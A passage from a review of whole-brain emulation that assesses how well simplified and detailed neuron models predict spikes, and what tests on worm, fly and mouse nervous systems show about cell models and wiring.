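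In 2009 the organisers widened the window to 4 milliseconds and injected a current that simulated input from six groups of neurons, each changing its firing rate several times a second. *Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012) gives the winning score as 76.2% of the ceiling in one place and 71.6% in another. The winner was an integrate-and-fire model in which each spike raised the threshold by three amounts that faded at different speeds. The contestants tuned only those three amounts. The plain integrate-and-fire model could not exceed 38%.

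| Test | Input | Window | Plain integrate-and-fire | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, rat pyramidal neuron | Random current | 2 ms | no result | 72% (82% for the organisers' model) |
| 2008, pyramidal neuron | Imitated synapses | 2 ms | 48% | 91% |
| 2009, pyramidal neuron | Current from simulated neurons | 4 ms | 38% | 76% |
| 2009, fast-spiking inhibitory neuron | Current from simulated neurons | 4 ms | no result | about 100% |

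The percentages in the table are shares of the ceiling, so the raw scores are lower. Gerstner and Naud (2009) report in *How good are neuron models* that the winner predicted 59.6% of the pyramidal neuron's spikes and 81.6% of the inhibitory neuron's. The share of the ceiling matters more for an emulator, because an emulation doesn't have to reproduce the original brain's noise.

These results bear on Hanson's claim that nobody can tell how close the models are. The plain model scored low because it lacked adaptation, so a test on one cell can reveal at least some missing features without anyone building a whole brain. Such a test can detect only features that affect spikes within the length of the recording, and adaptation over 10 to 200 milliseconds is about the easiest to detect.

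The contests are weaker evidence that fine detail is unnecessary. Nobody entered a detailed model before the 2009 deadline, and one that arrived late would have come third, behind much simpler models. Perhaps the detail adds nothing under these conditions, or perhaps, as Gerstner and Naud suspected, nobody could find good values for a detailed model's nearly one hundred parameters.

They also noted that modellers had to tune each neuron's model separately, even for neurons of the same type. This tuning relies on recordings from an electrode in the cell, which someone emulating a brain from only a scan of a dead brain would not have.

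### Models of hundreds of cells

The competitions used very few neurons. The Allen Institute in Seattle later recorded from large numbers of cells in mouse visual cortex, using one standard procedure, and published the data with fitted models. In *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018) fitted point models to 645 neurons from 16 genetically modified mouse lines, each of which marks particular groups of neurons. They tested the models on three-second stretches of random current not used for fitting.

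They measured what share of the variation in spike timing each model explained at a resolution of 10 milliseconds. The plain integrate-and-fire model explained 70.2%. The most elaborate version, with currents that follow each spike and a threshold that adapts in two ways, explained 77.6%, though the team could fit it to only 253 of the cells. The plain model did far better here than in the competitions, but the two measures aren't the same, and the looser time resolution probably accounts for part of the difference.

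Some extra mechanisms made no difference alone and improved the predictions only when combined with others. A laboratory that followed Koch and Buice's rule and tested mechanisms one at a time would have rejected these.

Teeter and colleagues also found that inhibitory neurons were easier to predict than excitatory ones, as in the 2009 competition. Since most cortical neurons are excitatory, an average over cell types could overstate how well the models would predict neurons across a whole cortex.

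The Institute has fewer detailed models. Gouwens, Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, built multi-compartment models of 170 neurons whose shape and electrical responses they had measured. They searched for channel densities with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and selects the best. The models preserved the differences between groups of neurons when the team applied new stimuli.

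Progress since then has mostly been in the search for parameters. *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulator that calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error, much as developers do when training artificial neural networks. With 1,000 searches running in parallel, it found models that closely reproduced recordings from four of the Allen Institute's layer 5 neurons. These models had only around 25 parameters to fit, and a genetic algorithm on the same hardware did about as well. But when the team fitted a model with 1,390 parameters to simulated data, their method reached an error about a hundred times smaller than the genetic algorithm's. The search for parameters may therefore no longer be the main obstacle to models with different channel densities in every branch, but this search required the voltage in every branch, and measuring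 that in a living cell is still a major obstacle.

In a June 2026 preprint, *Accurately fitting biophysical neuron models to experimental voltage data enabled by meta-learning*, Ben-Shalom, Kim and colleagues first fitted models to simulated neurons whose true parameters they knew, to learn which features of a voltage trace best indicate that a model is near the truth. They then fitted models to ten real layer 5 neurons and compared the results with those of the Allen Institute's method. The new models matched the shape of the voltage significantly better. They were only slightly better at matching how the firing rate changes with the size of the current, and with ten cells that difference could easily be chance. The second comparison matters more for emulation, because other neurons receive a neuron's spikes, not the exact voltage at its cell body.

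The 2009 winner can't be compared directly with these models because each group measured something different. The competitions counted spikes predicted to within 4 milliseconds, Teeter and colleagues measured how much of the variation in spiking their models explained at a resolution of 10 milliseconds, and the newest methods are evaluated by their errors in features of the voltage trace. Running the new models on the 2009 data, which the organisers intended to keep available, would show whether 17 years of work have improved spike prediction.

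### Computation in the dendrites

An electrode at the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where most signals arrive. Experiments since the 1990s have shown that dendrites do more than pass current along, so a modeller can't work out their effect from the cell's shape alone.

Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999) recorded from the cell body and the upper dendrite of layer 5 neurons in rats. A spike at the cell body travels backwards into the dendrites. If it meets an input to the upper dendrite within a few milliseconds, calcium channels in that dendrite open and produce a long pulse, which can make the cell body fire a burst of spikes. The same dendritic input alone may have little effect. Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004) found a similar effect in thinner branches, where two inputs close together on one branch could produce much more than the sum of their separate effects, while inputs on different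 branches roughly added up.

Human neurons have longer dendrites than rodent neurons, and researchers can study them in healthy cortex that surgeons sometimes have to remove when operating on epilepsy or tumours. Gidon and colleagues (2020) found an unusual calcium spike in the dendrites of human neurons from layers 2 and 3. The spike was largest when the input just reached its threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger. In a simulation, this let a single branch respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once, a task that no single unit of a classic artificial neural network can perform. The team recorded the spikes in living tissue but only simulated the calculation, and nobody knows whether a person's brain uses it.

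Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2018) found that signals from the distant dendrites faded more on their way to the cell body in human layer 5 neurons than in rat ones. Even spikes in the dendrites had less influence on the cell's output, and the human cells fired fewer bursts. So modellers can't model a human neuron by simply enlarging a rat one. Human dendrites may do more computing locally, while each branch has less influence on when the cell fires.

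*Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* describes a model with one compartment for the cell body and one for the upper dendrite. Its predictions reached 72% of the ceiling when experimenters injected random currents at both places. A version with a passive dendrite, which only conducts and filters current, reached 53%. The 2009 competition included a similar test, with electrodes 600 to 700 micrometres apart. The best entry, a threshold model with two added equations for the dendrite, reached 83.8%.

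These results favour fairly simple cell models more than the complexity of dendrites might suggest, since adding one compartment captured much of what the passive model missed. But a single electrode in one dendrite only very crudely imitates thousands of synapses on dozens of branches. Gerstner and Naud thought threshold models could not handle calcium spikes that many scattered synapses trigger together, or how inhibition can block a spike travelling back up a dendrite. To test whether a model captures such effects, experimenters have to stimulate many points on a living dendrite at chosen moments, usually with light, and score the model's predictions for new patterns.

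### A deep network that matches a simulated neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, asked how large an artificial neural network must be to do what one cortical neuron does. They simulated a detailed multi-compartment model of a rat layer 5 neuron receiving random spikes at its synapses. Then they trained networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at each synapse. The networks needed five to eight layers of artificial units to match the model closely.

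The researchers then removed NMDA receptors, a kind of synaptic channel, from the neuron model. Current through these receptors grows sharply as the local voltage rises, so neighbouring synapses strengthen one another's effects. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to reproduce the neuron model's behaviour, so most of the difficulty came from this one well-known mechanism in the dendrites.

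The network was trained to match a detailed simulation of a neuron, not a living cell, so even a perfect match would show only that it had learned the simulation's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the simulation omitted some process, such as the slow effects of a neuromodulator, the network omitted it too. The result is evidence about how complicated the simulation is, and about real neurons only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

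The number of layers needed to match the neuron depends on the kind of network, although reports of this work sometimes treat it as a measure of the neuron's complexity. Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated neuron using a unit with slowly fading internal memories and fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the original networks. Replacing the detailed model in an emulation would therefore probably take much less computation than the 2021 result suggests.

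Comparisons between species are more robust, because researchers can use the same kind of network for both. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that at every depth tried, networks matched a model of a human neuron from layers 2 and 3 less accurately than a model of its rat counterpart. The human model has larger, more branched dendrites and steeper NMDA effects. If the two models are about equally faithful to their cells, emulating a human brain may require more complicated cell models than emulating a rodent brain, and cell models that suffice for a mouse would not necessarily suffice for a person.

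### Different parameters, same behaviour

The best-known demonstration of degeneracy comes from Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), who studied a simulated version of the stomatogastric circuit in lobsters and crabs. Part of this circuit produces a steady rhythm in which three kinds of neuron fire in turn. They built several versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of channels, and connected them with synapses of different strengths to make about 20 million circuits.

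About a fifth of the circuits fired in the right order. Roughly 450,000, or one in 45 of all the circuits, also fell within the range measured in real animals for features such as rhythm period and burst length. Some of these had very different channels and synapses from one another. Real animals seem to vary in this way too. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) found that the amount of a given channel in the same identified neuron varied two- to fourfold between crabs.

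Similar results hold for models of single cells in the mammalian cortex. *Higher-order interactions in neuronal function* (2025) collected more than 110,000 parameter sets for a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, and tens of thousands for each of two other types, that all passed the same fitting test. The test was fairly loose, since a model could pass while lying several standard deviations from the average cell of its type. The number of passing sets therefore depends as much on the test as on the neuron.

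Degeneracy could help brain emulation, because a modeller could compensate for an error in one channel by adjusting another, even without knowing where the error was.

Models that behave identically under one set of conditions can behave differently under another. Suppose a neuron's firing in a test depends only on the total of two conductances, A and B. One model has A = 3 and B = 1, and another has A = 1 and B = 3. Both totals are 4, so the models fire identically. If a neuromodulator then halves A, the totals become 2.5 and 3.5, so their firing now differs. Further testing under the original conditions could not have distinguished them.

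Real circuits behave this way too. Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed the stomatogastric circuits of crabs and found that the rhythm kept its pattern over a wide range of temperatures. At higher temperatures it broke down, in different ways in different animals. Evolution has evidently tuned each crab's mixture to work at the temperatures crabs usually meet, but a mixture that a modeller fits at one temperature may not work at others.

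Degeneracy also makes averages risky. Golowasch and colleagues (2002) averaged the conductances of many versions of a model neuron that all fired in the same way, and the resulting model fired differently. This happens when the combinations of conductances that produce a firing pattern lie along a curve, because the average of points on a curve usually lies off it. An emulation that gave every neuron the average conductances of its type could therefore get the firing wrong, even if the averages were exactly right.

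Ben-Shalom and colleagues argue that when different parameter sets look equally good, the reason is often that modellers compare only a few hand-picked features of the voltage, rather than anything in the biology. In a simulated neuron with 24 parameters, their method came 17% closer to the true values, on a logarithmic scale, than the Allen Institute's method did. It did best when it used many different stimuli together. But they don't claim that a recording at the cell body can identify every parameter, and nobody can check the values recovered for the ten living cells, because those cells' true conductances were never measured.

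Both sides can be right, because they looked at different outputs. Many circuits can produce the same rhythm because a rhythm has few features, but far fewer models can reproduce a full voltage trace under twenty stimuli. Deistler and colleagues got an intermediate result, in which some conductances stayed within narrow limits and others could vary widely, even with a simulated recording from every branch. If Ben-Shalom and colleagues' fitted models correctly predicted how the same living cells responded to a drug that blocks one kind of channel, that would be strong evidence for their view. If models that fitted equally well predicted different responses to the drug, the degeneracy would be a problem for brain emulation, whatever its cause.

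### From a recorded cell to a scanned one

Most of these tests use currents that an experimenter designed. Where researchers have tried more natural input, simple models have predicted spikes well, at least for neurons near the senses. In the 2009 competition, one data set came from a neuron in a living animal's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Contestants knew when its input arrived from the retina, and the winning threshold model predicted 90.5% of its spikes. *Parameter estimation of neuron models using in-vitro and in-vivo electrophysiological data* reports models fitted to 110 cells in living animals, and for many of them the predictions came close to the cell's own reliability. A relay neuron with one dominant input is an easy case, though. A neuron deep in the cortex receives thousands of inputs, and nobody can record them all while it works.

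A larger limitation is that the tests were too short to assess plasticity. Each trial in the 2009 competition lasted a minute, and contestants used the first 38 seconds to predict the last 22. A proper test of plasticity would involve recording a neuron, letting the animal learn something over several days, and then checking whether the model had changed in the same way as the cell, but an electrode inside a cell rarely stays in place for more than an hour or two.

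Neuromodulators are also mostly missing, because the experimenter keeps the composition of the fluid around the tissue slice constant. Gerstner and Naud point out that threshold models cannot predict the effects of drugs or other chemical changes around the cell, because they contain no channels for a chemical to act on. Hodgkin–Huxley models can, if they include the right channels. So the models that won the competitions are poorly suited to predicting a neuromodulator's effects, unless someone remeasures each cell type under each chemical.

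All the models described so far also drew on a recording from the cell being modeled, whereas an emulator would have to derive each neuron's parameters from preserved tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. They expect it to become more pressing because researchers are learning to map ever larger brains but will be able to record only a fraction of the cells in them.

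One approach is to identify each neuron's type from its shape and chemistry, then give it parameters that laboratories have measured in other cells of that type. Teeter and colleagues found some support for this. The parameters of their models could distinguish genetically marked groups of neurons about as well as ordinary electrical measurements could. But telling groups apart is easier than predicting how an individual neuron behaves. Researchers could use existing data to measure how much accuracy the approach loses. They would score each recorded neuron using parameters fitted to other neurons of its type, then compare the result with the score of its own model.

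Another approach starts from the genes a cell is using. Bernaerts, Deistler and colleagues (2025), in *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology*, used measurements of both electrical responses and gene activity from each mouse neuron. They fitted Hodgkin–Huxley models to the responses, then looked for statistical links between the models' parameters and the activity of particular genes. Several ion channel genes helped predict the matching conductances. An emulator needs this kind of rule, but gene activity is an indirect guide to channels. A cell can store, modify or remove the proteins after making them, and gene activity measured for the whole cell does not show where on the dendrites the channels ended up.

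Scans that label the channel proteins would avoid part of this problem. They would still have to show which channels are working and how strongly they respond, since a cell can change a channel's behaviour by attaching a small chemical group to it. Encouragingly, a synapse's size, which can be measured directly under a microscope, is reliably linked to its strength, which a model must include. Researchers have not yet established similar rules for most of a neuron's other properties.

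A small-scale direct test would be possible with present methods. One team would record neurons under many stimuli, then preserve and scan the same tissue. A second team would receive only the scan, build the models and predict the recordings, and the organisers would score the predictions as they did in 2009. If the models came close to the ceiling for neurons chosen at random, one of the hardest steps in emulation would look much nearer. If they did little better than a model of the average neuron, an emulator would still lack the parameters for a preserved brain, even if models fitted living cells extremely well.

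## Tests on the nervous systems of worms, flies and mice

Researchers can test many cell models at once in worms and flies, because biologists have mapped the complete wiring of both. A modeller can put simple cell models into the mapped wiring, stimulate the network and compare its response with the animal's. If the two match, most of the detail in real cells probably doesn't matter for that behaviour. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the cell models or the map may be wrong, or the behaviour may depend on signals that don't travel along the wiring.

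### The worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986. It shows 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current flow directly between neurons. An ordinary computer can run a model of that size, but nobody has built a model that biologists accept as an emulation.

The most complete attempt so far is BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that builds on OpenWorm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it represents 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. Its developers checked five of the cell models against electrical recordings and chose parameters for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those measured in real neurons by calcium imaging, which uses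 a fluorescent protein to show when cells are active.

The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had tuned the synapses to match this kind of data, so the error measures how well the model fits rather than how well it predicts. In a simulated body, the model crawls in a zigzag towards a chemical, as real worms do. But a zigzag is so simple that many incorrect models could probably produce one.

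Most of the worm's cell properties are still guesses. An electrode can measure a neuron's voltage directly and precisely, but the experimenter has to immobilise the worm and cut it open, and can reach only one or a few cells at a time. Fluorescent voltage sensors can record several cells at once in a living, moving worm, but their signals are weak. Laboratories have measured few of the worm's ion channels directly, so OpenWorm's developers borrowed values from related channels in other species. Wiring maps have limits too, since two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, and older maps often miss gap junctions.

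Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread. They engineered worms so that a pulse of light could activate one chosen neuron while a microscope recorded calcium activity in the rest of the head. In 113 worms, they stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. Their atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

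The team compared the atlas with a model based on the wiring. The model took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene activity, and the speed of the cells' responses from common assumptions. Pairs of cells with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Across all pairs, however, the model's R² (which is 1 for a perfect prediction) was below zero, meaning that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

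Incorrect connection strengths or signs could have caused the mismatch, so the team fitted both to the measurements without adding connections. Agreement improved but remained poor.

Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also release neuropeptides, which can diffuse to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapses with. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, but still poorly. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in mutants, and these signals were about as fast as the others. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should hardly have reacted.

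The fit was poor even in the mutants, so neuropeptides are unlikely to be the only cause. Incorrect assumptions about the cells are an obvious possible cause, but the experiment can't distinguish their effect from that of noise in the recordings. The engineered worms were also unhealthy, crawling at about an eighth of the normal speed when free to move, so their signalling may not have been normal.

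Other modellers have started from recordings of the worm's neural activity. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* (2024) used such recordings to fit a model of how each neuron's activity depends on the earlier activity of the neurons that connect to it. The modellers then activated one simulated neuron and followed the effect on another. The effect depended on what the network was already doing, so they repeated the test from five different moments in a real recording.

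*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) applies the same kind of test to neurons that control crawling. The researchers stimulated the model's main neurons one at a time and mapped the effects to compare them with the atlas. Without stimulation, the network settled into a state that favoured forward movement.

Measured responses do seem useful. Randi and colleagues predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better with a simulation built from their atlas of measured responses than with one built from the wiring.

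### Why the worm has taken so long

In 2011 David Dalrymple was starting Nemaload, a project to stimulate and record the worm's neurons with light. He wrote that he would be extremely surprised if emulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. The project ended in 2013. In 2021 a post on LessWrong was titled *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*.

Sceptics argue that if a complete map of the worm's 302 neurons has not led to an emulation in 40 years, the hard part must be modelling the cells rather than mapping them, and emulating a human brain must be far out of reach. The atlas gives this view some support, and so does the worm's chemistry. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor it activates, but none of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

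The other explanation is that hardly anyone has tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, in any species. OpenWorm is a community project, and Stephen Larson, its long-time leader, said in 2021 that the field needed its own equivalent of the Allen Institute. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how each of the worm's neurons turns inputs into outputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, but have not published a budget.

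The necessary tools also arrived late, so for most of the 40 years since 1986 nobody could have collected the data that a good model needs. Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and a colouring method that lets them identify almost every neuron came only in 2021. Schons adds that the worm is unusually hard to record while it moves, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

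Both sides can agree that the missing knowledge is largely about cells, but the atlas is too recent to settle how hard that knowledge is to get. Haspel's proposal would be a good test of that. If it produced a model that predicted the worm's response to untested combinations of stimuli, the long delay would seem to be mostly due to a lack of money and tools. If the model still failed, the sceptics would have a much stronger case, because no other animal with a mapped nervous system is so cheap to study.

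### A fly brain with one cell model

Before anyone had mapped a whole fly brain, modellers had to guess much of its wiring. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) covers 20,089 neurons, about 14% of the total, with roughly a million predicted synapses. A similar model from 2022 used the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers could learn little from such models about what particular neurons do, so more detailed cell models evidently did not make up for poor wiring.

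The first whole-brain map of an adult fly allowed the opposite approach. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) connected 127,400 neurons according to the map and gave them all the same leaky integrate-and-fire model, with the same resting voltage, threshold and speed of response. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells, a property that software had predicted from the microscope images.

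The model has one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse. The team set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. At that strength, a spike arriving at one synapse raises a neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The firing threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses are active almost at once, or if weaker input adds up over time.

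Next, the team simulated activating or silencing particular neurons and compared the results with experiments on living flies. In the largest test, they used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region in real flies and watched whether the proboscis extended.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
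| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types (95%). Always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 92 of them (87%), so the model's overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. But the model also identified ten of the 14 types that do extend the proboscis, all of which that strategy would have missed, and it wrongly predicted extension for only one type.

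Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct. Without the test of 106 types, the figure is 84%.

Some of the successes were surprising. Taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e seemed to attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, but not strongly enough to stop a fly from responding to very concentrated sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

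In another case, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae form 103 and 78 synapses on the same neuron in a grooming circuit. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate the neuron strongly, and calcium imaging showed the same. The synapse counts alone might not have suggested this difference. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the other group's effect, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

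These results depended on the wiring. With the real connection strengths, activating the sugar neurons always activated MN9. When the team shuffled the strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations. By contrast, overall accuracy fell only to 88% when the team made every synapse 30% stronger, and to 85% when they made every synapse 30% weaker, after adjusting the sensory input to compensate.

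The model was more sensitive to errors about whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues normally treat the neurotransmitter glutamate as inhibitory, although it can also excite cells in flies. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation, and the false alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

The failures also suggest what simple cell models leave out. One type of neuron, called Usnea, is needed for feeding in real flies, but the model predicted that it was not. Blocking a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so Usnea probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include. Another type, Phantom, inhibits a neuron that inhibits part of the feeding circuit. Activating Phantom in a real fly may therefore lift that inhibition. In the model it has no effect,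 because every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to lift.

This silence greatly limits the test. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, about 0.4% of the simulated brain. Each run lasted one second. Zanichelli and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels. The model has no hunger or learning, and nobody has tested it on flight or courtship. Shiu and colleagues think its exact firing rates are probably wrong.

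The result is strong evidence that very simple cell models can predict which neurons take part in some short reflexes, given the wiring and whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. It provides little evidence about the slower processes that an emulation would also need.

### A visual system trained on a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues let the cells differ. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They used a detailed map of a small area to build a repeating network of about 45,000 neurons that covers the central part of the fly's view.

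Each neuron in the model has a single voltage and sends out a smoothly varying signal instead of spikes, like many neurons in the fly's visual system. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a speed of response. Each kind of connection has its own strength per synapse. The model has 734 free parameters.

The team set these numbers by training the network to report the direction and speed of movement at each point in scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, without fitting them to recordings of the cells. The trained model's predictions agreed with measurements of real neurons from 26 earlier studies. For instance, different cells responded to brightening and to darkening, and the cell types T4 and T5 responded to movement in particular directions, as they do in flies. This agreement depended on the model having the right wiring and the right signs.

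Training a model on a circuit's task is one way to set the parameters of cells that nobody has recorded, which an emulator working from a scan would have to do. But the researchers had to know what the circuit was for, which partly supports Steven Byrnes's view that people need to understand a circuit to model it correctly. Detecting motion is easy to turn into a training task, whereas nobody can write down the task of most circuits in the human cortex.

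### Simulated bodies

Attaching a brain model to a simulated body lets modellers test behaviour as well as neural activity. It can also make the brain model look better than it is, because another program may be producing much of the behaviour.

NeuroMechFly is a virtual fly with 65 body segments. Its 2024 version can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles, and it used Lappalainen's network for vision when following another fly. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published another virtual fly, which walks and makes rapid turns in flight much as real flies do. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained partly to imitate recorded flies, so its skill isn't evidence about how well models of fly cells work.

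A fish model called simZFish shows the same problem in a vertebrate. Its network represents groups of neurons as single units, yet it can control a swimming robot that uses vision to hold its position in moving water. A model can evidently reproduce this behaviour without representing single cells.

Claims made in 2026 that someone had already emulated a fly in a virtual body need the same scrutiny. The map that Shiu and colleagues used covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move its legs and wings. Anyone who attaches the Shiu model to a body therefore has to replace those circuits with something else. A useful check would be to shuffle the connections in the brain model. If the virtual fly still walked and groomed normally, those behaviors could not be attributed to the brain model.

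Researchers now have a map of one male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, so they could try to model the whole path from sense organ to muscle. In May 2026, an Allen Institute article still described existing models of whole worm and fly brains as "basic" and a full emulation of a fly as not yet achieved.

### Why a larger cortex model is not necessarily a better one

No one has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse or rat brain, so simulations of these brains test cell models and guessed wiring at the same time. The Blue Brain Project's 2015 model of rat cortex had about 31,000 neurons. A version published in 2024 has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and covers 36 cubic millimetres.

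The neurons in both versions have many compartments. For the newer version, the team adjusted the densities of ion channels until the cell models fired like neurons recorded in tissue slices. They estimated the wiring with a program that placed copies of reconstructed neurons in a virtual block of cortex, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density of synapses looked realistic. Noisy currents stood in for synapses from the rest of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's spontaneous activity was comparable to that of living animals, and that it reproduced the timing of responses to whisker movements to within milliseconds. The team also recreated five laboratory experiments, but had used two of them to calibrate the model.

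Even the successful comparisons are hard to interpret. The model represents a part of the cortex that doesn't specialise in whiskers, and it combines data from rats and mice, and from young and adult animals. Its activity may also look right because errors in the cell models and the wiring cancel out.

The newer model has about 135 times as many neurons as the 2015 version, but most of the extra neurons are copies of the same types, with the same mistakes, so its cells are not proportionally better tested. The larger model allows new tests, such as whether signals travel correctly between neighbouring regions, but it still has to pass them.

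In 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This was an achievement in computing, but the team had to infer how individual neurons connect because nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex.

A much smaller simulation provides better evidence about cell models. Yazan Billeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons at the centre and 179,000 simpler ones around them. They adjusted the connections layer by layer until the firing rates resembled recordings from living mice. They also built a version with the same connections in which every neuron was a single point. Both versions produced similar firing rates.

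This is one of the few direct comparisons between simple and detailed cells in the same network, and it favours the simple ones. But the team had tuned both versions to match firing rates, so agreement on those rates is not surprising. A 2023 study then tested the detailed version on the pattern of currents flowing into and out of cells at different depths of the cortex. The model did not reproduce this pattern until the researchers changed its connection strengths and added feedback from other brain areas. A model with point neurons can't be tested this way, because its neurons have no length for current to flow along.

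| Model | Neurons | Cell model | What the modellers fitted | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 136 | Many compartments, 14 types of channel | Synapses, to match calcium imaging | Typical error of 0.28 in correlations, and zigzag crawling |
| Shiu and colleagues, fly | 127,400 | Identical integrate-and-fire points | Strength of one synapse | 91% of 164 predictions correct |
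| Lappalainen and colleagues, fly | about 45,000 | Non-spiking points that differ by type | 734 parameters, by training on motion | Agreed with 26 earlier studies |
| Billeh and colleagues, mouse | about 231,000 | Detailed at the centre, points around it | Connection strengths, to match firing rates | Realistic firing rates, but incorrect current flow |
| Blue Brain Project, 2024, rat | 4.2 million | Many compartments | Channels, synapses and background input | Activity resembled recordings |

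The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. But the two fly models, which use measured wiring and very simple cell models, make the most precise predictions about individual types of neuron. The largest model in the table has the most detailed cells, but its tests are among the least specific.

### How much wiring determines

Simple cell models worked fairly well in the fly's feeding circuit but badly in the worm's head. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar offer a partial explanation in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). Their theory is about recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back to the neurons they came from.

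The researchers used pairs of artificial networks, in which a "teacher" stood for a real brain and a "student" stood for a model of it. The student had the same connections and synaptic strengths as the teacher but started with the wrong cell properties, such as how easily each neuron became active and how steeply its output rose with its input. They then trained the student by changing only those properties.

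When they trained the student to produce the same overall output as the teacher, it often succeeded, but its neurons' activity was quite different from the teacher's. Even a perfect wiring map, combined with the right output, therefore did not determine what the individual neurons did. They then trained students to match the recorded activity of some of the teacher's neurons. With enough recordings, the student also predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, so recording a small share of a large network could be enough. Students without the teacher's wiring could match the recorded neurons and still predict the others incorrectly.

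A single neuron that excites itself shows why loops cause trouble. Suppose its activity r follows

τ dr/dt = −r + g w r,

where τ is the neuron's own response time, w is the strength of the connection back to itself, and g is its gain, or how strongly it responds to input. When gw is less than 1, activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − gw). Let τ be 20 milliseconds and w be 1. If g is 0.5, activity fades with a time constant of 40 milliseconds. If g is 0.98, the time constant is one second, and if g is 0.99, it is two seconds. If g is slightly above 1, the activity grows instead of fading. The wiring is the same in every case, and a scan that recorded only w could not tell them apart.

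The same error has a much smaller effect without a loop. If a signal passes through three neurons in a row and the model's gain is 1% too high in each, the final signal is about 3% too strong. The fly's feeding reflex is closer to this case, because the signal takes a fairly short path from the tongue to a muscle. That may be why the predictions of Shiu and colleagues held despite such large changes in synaptic strength. Much of the cortex is full of loops, so crude cell models are likely to do worse there unless modellers also have recordings.

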